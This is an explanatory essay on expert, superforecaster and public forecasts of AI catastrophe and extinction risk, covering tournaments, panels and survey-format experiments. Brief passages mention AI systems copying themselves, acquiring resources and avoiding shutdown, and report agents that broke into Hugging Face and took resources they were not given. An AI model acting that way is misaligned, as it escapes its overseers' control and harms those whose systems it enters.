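Researchers who answer the AI Impacts survey are paid the same whether their probabilities are good or bad, and they never have to defend them. A forecasting tournament changes both. The organisers define each event and set its deadline before anyone answers. Participants write down their reasons, read other people's, and may revise their forecasts. When a deadline passes, the organisers score the forecasts and reward the accurate ones.

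Forecasting questions need carefully defined events. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. With looser wording, people who had expected a restriction and people who hadn't could both have claimed to be right.

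Scoring gives people a reason to say what they believe. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks an event has a 30% chance and wants a low Brier score. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 10% to seem level-headed or 50% to seem concerned, her expected score worsens to 0.25.

This doesn't work directly for human extinction, since no one who correctly predicted it would be alive to collect a prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that indicate who is right about the long run. A few months later the Institute began a tournament designed to get around these problems.

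### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, most of whom had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a contest run by a US intelligence research agency. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Only about 30 of these experts specialised in AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These numbers seem to be swapped, because she also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

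Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The Institute offered participants money for giving persuasive reasons as well as for forecasting accurately.

For forecasts about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probabilities and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and closer guesses earned higher scores. Some evidence suggests that people who are good at this are also good at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether they are also better at forecasting for 2100.

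These were the median answers about AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

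The AI experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters' for AI catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. If we divide each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe, extinction makes up about a sixth of the superforecasters' catastrophe risk and a quarter of the experts'.

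Even the tournament's experts gave lower estimates than some people quoted in newspapers. They put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2050 at 1.1%, while Hubinger puts it at more than 10% within ten years. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose own estimate had been 33%, admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that it was "awkward" to be so far from both the experts and the superforecasters.

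The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Alexander suggests this may be because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

They gave low probabilities but still thought the subject deserved attention. When the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the various dangers, both groups gave the largest share to AI. But when the survey after the tournament asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these dangers, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

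The people who were best at guessing others' forecasts gave lower risks of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This is weak evidence that the low estimates are better, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. In addition, superforecasters beat the experts only at guessing what superforecasters would say, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

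### Why four months of argument changed few minds

The tournament's organisers hoped to find out whether informed people with opposite views could persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

In the published version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organisers (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) say the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when they can't be proved wrong for decades. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they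 overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

The second pattern does suggest a bias. The first can also be explained without bias, because anyone who thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses people should give a low risk for the years before that and a higher one afterwards. In fact, the most and least worried participants largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the original report that a reader quotes under the Institute's announcement. This helps explain the deadlock. If one person gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction and another gives 0.1%, but they expect the same things to happen before 2030, events before then will give neither of them much reason to change their estimate.

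Some participants blamed the format. One wrote in the same discussion that he had often changed his mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, where most of the tournament took place. Another remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question by the time they arrived. The teams were large and mostly anonymous. Many of the experts who were supposed to persuade others also left, with 51% of experts dropping out compared with 19% of superforecasters.

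These complaints are reasonable, but a better chat system probably wouldn't have closed an eightfold gap. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. Language models largely drafted that report under human direction. The Institute later ran a smaller exchange between sceptics and worried people to find out what they really disagreed about.

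### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved by mid-2025. Four of these concerned how well AI systems would do on tests. Three were about MATH (problems from mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

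Both groups had expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

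If the Olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.95 and the experts' is about 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters by all four results. Each result favours the experts by only two to four to one. The Olympiad result, for example, was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. The four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they all depend on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this overstates the evidence because the results aren't independent.

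Forecasters had made the same mistake before this tournament. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) describes forecasts for MATH and MMLU, where the first year's results fell at the far upper end of what the forecasters had thought possible. The AI experts its author talked to had also expected lower scores.

In climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon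 capture.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which predicted no change and a continuation of current trends. The Institute says these rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Losing to them reflects less badly on the forecasters than it might seem, because a rule that always predicts no change would also put the chance of extinction at zero, and would appear perfectly accurate until extinction happened.

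The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run fears to take seriously. They divided participants into four groups by how accurately they had forecast 2022 to 2025, then compared the groups' estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the less accurate ones.

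### Whether to trust superforecasters over specialists

The follow-up considerably weakens the argument for strongly favoring the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the specialists' 3%. That argument relied on the superforecasters' record of being right, which the specialists lacked. But the superforecasters earned their record mainly on political and economic questions with deadlines of a year or two. In the tournament, they were no more accurate overall than the specialists, and they were less accurate on AI.

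It does seem fair to conclude that the superforecasters of 2022 should have expected faster AI progress, and that their estimates of AI risk were therefore somewhat too low by their own lights. We can get a rough idea of how much too low. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants how likely human extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, which it defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour. These are the medians for the people who answered, next to what the same people had said in the tournament:

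| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

A typical superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.2% to about 1%. The increase might be larger if AGI arrived by 2035, because that would leave more years before 2100 for something to go wrong. Even when both groups assume AGI arrives, the experts' estimate is still six times as high. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after such AI exists, which a score on a mathematics test can't settle.

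For the same reason, being less wrong about MMLU doesn't show that the specialists are right about extinction. Someone can correctly predict that AI will win a gold medal and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. The specialists' 3% estimate is the median of 29 people who stayed to the end of a tournament that half the experts had left. They might also, like the hydrogen experts, expect too much of the technology they know best.

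Other forecasters also have good records. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the estimated chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 1.9% when Hadshar compiled her comparison, about midway between the figures for the two groups in the tournament. A commenter under the Institute's announcement notes that Samotsvety, a team that has done exceptionally well in other contests, also gives higher risks than the average superforecaster, though he admits that these are just a few examples he happened to notice. In the discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, another commenter says the questions are hard to compare directly but thinks the gap is too large to be explained by differences in wording. Anyone who wants to defer to "good forecasters" therefore has to choose which ones, and the choice could change the estimate severalfold.

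The tournament's next questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A tournament that ended in October 2022 records what people thought before ChatGPT came out. Since June 2025 the Institute has been running the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people five or six new questions about once a month and is due to continue for at least three years. According to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Institute pays experts $2,000 a year for full participation, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

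Asking the same people repeatedly avoids a problem with the AI Impacts surveys, where a change between rounds may only mean that different researchers replied. In spring 2026 the panel returned to a question from its first round about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that places electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases reflect real changes of opinion, although most people's views changed only slightly.

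The superforecasters moved further, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts. Both groups give an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, this time defined as AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. The superforecasters also expect that by 2028 AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expect this by 2030. So scepticism about AI progress, which was clear among the superforecasters in 2022, no longer distinguishes them from the experts.

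Both may still be underestimating it. The panel predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of about three and a half hours at that success rate. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

### Whom the panel counts as an expert

The Institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. It drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff at AI companies, and researchers at policy organisations, and it let invited people recommend others. About 4,000 people were on the lists, and 280 of them (7%) had completed at least one survey by the end of the third round. Recruits from other routes brought the number of experts to 339, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

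People with ties to effective altruism were more willing to join, making up 14% of those on the original lists but 28% of those who replied. This group includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk, whatever they think of the movement. Staff at leading AI companies were less willing, making up 18% of those on the lists but 8% of those who replied.

Murphy and colleagues correct for this by weighting. For example, to reduce a group from 28% of the sample to 14%, they would count each of its members as half a person and everyone else as about 1.2. In practice, they adjust for age, sex, region and several other traits at once. They say the weighting made no meaningful difference to their results.

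That is reassuring about the questions they checked, which were mostly about topics like AI's electricity use and its role at work. It's less reassuring about catastrophe, where ties to a movement that worries about it could matter much more. Weighting also can't correct for differences within a group, for example if the economists who joined are more worried than economists of the same age and location who declined.

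### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The panel's ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was the first to cover catastrophic risk at length. The question concerned an AI-related global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which would now mean over 800 million deaths.

Panellists answered for two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers and little more. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

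| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, which the experts may well think unlikely. It also doesn't measure extinction or P(doom), because most catastrophes of this kind would leave billions of people alive, and a permanent loss of control without mass death wouldn't count as one. The headline "experts see 10% chance of AI doom" would therefore be wrong about both the condition and the outcome.

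A world in which AI advances rapidly probably differs in other ways too, such as how hard companies and governments are competing. Some of the extra risk may come from those differences, so the figures don't show that slowing AI down would make the world five times safer. Still, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed on whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

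### Combining the two answers into one figure

To get a single probability, a reader has to decide how likely rapid progress is. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress and every other future is slow, the risk by 2100 is *p* × 10% + (1 − *p*) × 2%. For other years, only the two percentages change:

| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
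| 25% | 0.31% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.54% | 3% | 6% |
| 75% | 0.77% | 4% | 8% |

Each additional ten percentage points of probability assigned to rapid AI progress adds 0.8 points to the estimated risk by 2100. Two people who agree with the panel about everything except the speed of AI progress could therefore reasonably estimate the risk at 3% and 8%.

The panel's scenarios also include moderate progress. In its first round, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid and 28% to say it had been slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. These are forecasts of a vote and not quite probabilities, but they are a reasonable place to start. If we guess that moderate progress carries a 5% risk, the total by 2100 is 0.23 × 10% + 0.49 × 5% + 0.28 × 2% ≈ 5.3%. Guesses from 2% to 10% for moderate progress give totals from 3.8% to 7.8%.

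In the 2022 tournament, extinction made up between a sixth and a quarter of the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the same share applies here, the panel's 5.3% risk of catastrophe implies roughly a 1% risk of extinction. This estimate combines medians from different people in different years, so nobody on the panel necessarily believes it, but it summarizes the panel more fairly than 10% would.

### AI's share of the danger, and a comparison with 2022

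The median expert also put the risk of an equally large catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The Institute calculated the share of the total risk that each person attributed to AI, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Dividing the 2% risk from AI in the slow scenario by 30% gives a total risk of a little under 7%. The risk from other causes is then about 5% in either scenario, so the experts seem to think AI adds to the existing dangers.

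Some panellists questioned whether AI risk can be separated from older dangers. They argued that AI is becoming involved in every path to catastrophe, so it will soon be hard to imagine a war or a pandemic in which it plays no part. Others replied that the older dangers are already large without AI. If the first group is right, some of AI's 67% consists of nuclear wars and pandemics that have been counted as AI catastrophes.

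In the 2022 study, AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, with no assumption about the speed of progress. In the 2026 study, which used the same threshold for catastrophe, experts gave about 5% overall, and 10% even if AI matches the best humans by 2030. The overall estimate is lower in the later study, even though AI has advanced faster than the 2022 experts expected.

The most likely explanation is that the Institute asked different people. According to a passage a commenter quotes from the Institute's 2023 tournament report, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The new panel is much broader, and its weighting reduces the influence of people with such ties to about an eighth of the total. People may also have grown less worried as they got used to AI, but the studies can't separate that from the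 change in participants. If the choice of experts can outweigh four years of rapid AI progress, expert estimates depend a good deal on who is chosen.

The 272 experts in the Delphi study seem much more pessimistic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that they saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years in 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered. Much of the contrast comes from the threshold for catastrophe. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a bad enough wave of fraud might qualify without killing anybody.

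The threshold can't explain the whole difference, though, because the panel also estimated the risk of smaller disasters, defined as a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. If the Delphi study's 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap a good deal, so the combined chance must be lower, but they would have to overlap almost completely to bring it down to 16%. Perhaps the Delphi experts were thinking of harm that builds up gradually and the panel of sudden accidents, or the Delphi study attracted more worried people.

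Superforecasters are more pessimistic than the experts about these smaller disasters, at 70%, and the public is much less pessimistic, at 35%. Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The Institute should be able to score these forecasts within most panellists' lifetimes, unlike the forecasts of extinction.

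## Experiments on how firm the estimates are

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, but researchers can test whether a person's estimate changes when they ask for it in another form or after the person has heard the best arguments against it. A stable estimate can still be wrong. But if changing the format changes the answer a lot, the original number was partly a product of the format.

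### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest effect of this kind comes from members of the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million).

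| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median estimate for AI risk was 40% of the median for total risk when respondents answered in percentages, and half of it in the other format. So they seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea of how large the danger is.

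The experiment gave respondents both a new format and a list of rare events. People who don't know what number to give tend to stay close to numbers they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who has just read the chances of a lightning strike or of a newborn becoming president may decide that extinction must be rarer still. Percentages also anchor answers, because they encourage whole numbers between 1 and 99. To separate the effects of the format and the examples, a survey would have to give some people percentages with rare examples, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others "1 in X" with common examples, such as the roll of a die.

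The lower figures are not necessarily what people really believe. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) gives reasons to distrust both formats. Percentages are awkward below 1%, where they need decimals. With "1 in X", readers have to compare denominators, and some take the larger denominator for the larger risk. A respondent who made that mistake could have written a very large X to express alarm. The paper recommends stating a risk in several formats together. Researchers could tell a respondent that her 2% means two chances in a hundred and her "1 in 30 million" means about 0.000003%, then ask which she stands by.

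Some respondents may also have understood the two surveys as asking different things. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star, and three others might have one. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer. If she asks whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6. Similarly, a person may know of nothing that makes extinction from AI likely and of nothing that rules it out. A request for a percentage may make them think about how nothing rules extinction out, while a list of very long odds may make them think about how nothing makes it likely.

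Katja Grace, whose surveys ask AI researchers for percentages, doubts that this experiment undermines their answers. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she says she knows of only one study that found the effect, and that the effect is surprisingly extreme. Even if it were common among highly numerate people, she adds, someone would still have to show that the "1 in X" answers are more reliable. She also points out that the people who have thought most about advanced AI give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than other people's. If reflection led people to the lower numbers, she argues, this group should give the lowest estimates, since they would have come across other rare events along the way.

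She is right that nobody should replace the researchers' 5% with one in several million because of this experiment. But her reasons give less support to the 5% itself. When two methods produce estimates that differ by a factor of 600,000, at least one is badly wrong, and we have no third method for telling which. Her argument from reflection also assumes that people who think about AI compare it with lightning strikes, and many may never do so.

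AI researchers and superforecasters would probably be harder to sway than the public, because they are more used to probabilities and many had opinions about AI before anyone surveyed them. But even a much smaller effect could change their estimates substantially. If the format changed researchers' answers by a factor of 600, a thousandth of its effect on the public's estimate for AI, their 5% would become about 1 in 12,000. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director says that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers may be too high or too low.

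### Two dates for the same machines

AI researchers' answers also depend on how a question is worded, at least when they predict dates. In the latest AI Impacts survey, they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Portfolio reports that the date was 2098 when the question asked about automating every occupation.

An occupation is made up of tasks, and HLMI by definition does every task better and more cheaply than people, so the date for automating all occupations should be no later than the date for HLMI. The organisers say they don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may be part of it. Perhaps people think of judges and nurses when they read "occupation", and of things a computer already does when they read "task". Because AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, differences between the people who answered are unlikely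 to explain a 56-year gap.

The same survey produced the 10% median for extinction or permanent disempowerment. If a respondent worked out that risk from her expected dates, the inconsistency in the dates would carry over to the risk. Suppose she thinks the danger begins when machines can do everything and is 0.1% a year from then on. For the century starting in 2024, she would put the risk at about 8% if she expects such machines in 2042 and under 3% if she expects them in 2098.

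There is little sign that researchers base their risk estimates on a particular forecast of when HLMI will arrive, since their median estimate of the risk did not rise between 2016 and 2023 as they came to expect HLMI sooner. The inconsistent dates may do little to undermine the risk estimates, but only for this reason.

AI Impacts calls its risk finding robust because four versions of the question all produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. But those versions used similar wording and were about much the same outcome, whereas the gap between the estimates for tasks and occupations appeared when the survey used two quite different descriptions of one development.

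Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent across wordings. She adds that the experts disagree so much that individually they must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the group as a whole might still do well. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not the effect of a wording that pushes everybody the same way. Both 2042 and 2098 are group answers, so averaging did not remove the gap between them.

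### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In the 2022 tournament, four months of discussion left sceptics and worried participants about as far apart as before. Some readers suspected that the sceptics had never properly heard the case for AI risk, or that the worried experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested both explanations with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds.

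They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other 11 participants, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. Every two weeks, each participant video-called someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's position.

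| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
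| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Existential catastrophe" was defined more narrowly here than in most discussions of P(doom). It covered only extinction or a collapse in which world population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world in which billions of people live comfortably under AI rule would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate for roughly this reason, after coming to think a takeover was more likely relative to a catastrophe.

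The discussion itself changed people's estimates even less than the medians suggest. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had begun to react to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap that remained, since the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The tournament's slow and mostly anonymous comment system doesn't explain it well either, since these participants spoke face to face.

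The sceptics' lack of movement is more striking than it looks. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% came to think there was a 10% chance that the other side's 25% was right. Her new estimate would be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 25% ≈ 2.6%, 26 times as high. A concerned participant who made the same concession would drop only from 25% to about 22.5%. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which would raise the sceptic's estimate only to about 0.18%. But on either method, a final median of 0.12% means that the typical sceptic gave the other side's number very little weight after 80 hours. That could be justified if the arguments were bad, but it is hard to reconcile with the humility about long-range forecasts that many participants expressed.

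Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers will be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

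An invented pair shows why a question about the near future may do so little:

- A worried forecaster puts the catastrophe at 25%. She gives a 50% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities, and would move to 30% if they did and 20% if they didn't.
- A sceptic puts it at 1%. He gives only a 10% chance to the finding, and would move to 5.5% if it came and 0.5% if it didn't.

They are 24 points apart now, and would be 24.5 apart after a positive finding and 19.5 apart after a negative one. If the true chance of a positive finding is 30%, midway between their guesses, the expected gap is 0.3 × 24.5 + 0.7 × 19.5 = 21 points. The three-point reduction comes entirely from their different predictions about what testers will find. If they had agreed on that probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 24, because the average estimate a person expects to hold after a test must equal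 her current one. So if the two sides have similar expectations for the next few years, as the most and least worried people in the tournament mostly did, test results due by 2030 are unlikely to bring their estimates together.

Recent events have begun to resemble part of this crux. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 acquired resources they were not given, although many of them gave up their own runs when they could have kept going. Rosenberg and colleagues report that theoretical arguments generally did not persuade the sceptics, who said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. Asking the same 11 people again would therefore be useful.

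The two groups also differed in which questions they found most informative. The concerned group's were mostly about whether researchers would make progress on alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Both groups also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would have changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people expect trusted peers to respond to new evidence, though people may also follow their friends.

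Over the next thousand years the two sides' estimates are much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the other side. These figures cover more than extinction, including AI halving the population through misalignment, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 through misalignment, accidents or misuse. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, nearly 20 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore expect most of the harm to come later, or to stop well short of extinction. They do not think AI is harmless, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

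The sceptics and the concerned group disagree about how soon AI will far surpass people in everything that matters, how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements reflect more general habits of thought. Each group chose a different reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is). The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. After eight weeks of discussion, neither group had found a good reason to prefer the other's reference class.

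### An evening at Harvard

People chosen because they disagreed strongly were bound to be hard to persuade. An audience at Harvard in March 2026 was instead a mix of newcomers to the subject and people who already knew it well. Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

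Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience just before and just after the event, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys and could be matched. They asked AI Impacts' general question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, and respondents answered in ranges. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

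| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with the experts. After the event, the newcomers had higher estimates. They were also more confident, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. An hour of argument is a weak reason to be more confident about extinction risk. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, so we can learn little from it except that none of the ten experts was persuaded to worry more.

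The study had no control group of similar people who answered both surveys but heard something else in between. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved up. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times as likely if upward moves were that common as it would be if moves up and down were equally likely, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the result doesn't show whether the argument persuaded people or whether they felt social pressure, since they answered in a room where the speaker had just argued that everyone will die. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the average rise is too large. Soares, whose talk was being tested, also helped to write the paper. Both surveys took place on the same evening, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

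Even with these flaws, the pattern by familiarity is plausible, and it raises a problem for surveys of AI researchers. Grace defends the 5% median partly by pointing out that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave it too. But if people with little background can move 12 points in an evening, those respondents' 5% could be quite easy to shift. A talk by an equally capable sceptic might well have lowered the same newcomers' estimates. A fair version of the experiment would randomly assign people to one speaker or the other.

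### The answers of 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general survey question, word for word, to 241 AI models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). He asked each model for a probability, a range it was 90% confident in, the most likely cause and a short explanation. He repeated every query five times at each available level of reasoning, meaning how much working out a model does before it answers. The queries cost about $35 in total.

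The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers who answered this question in 2023. Loss of control over AI was listed as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

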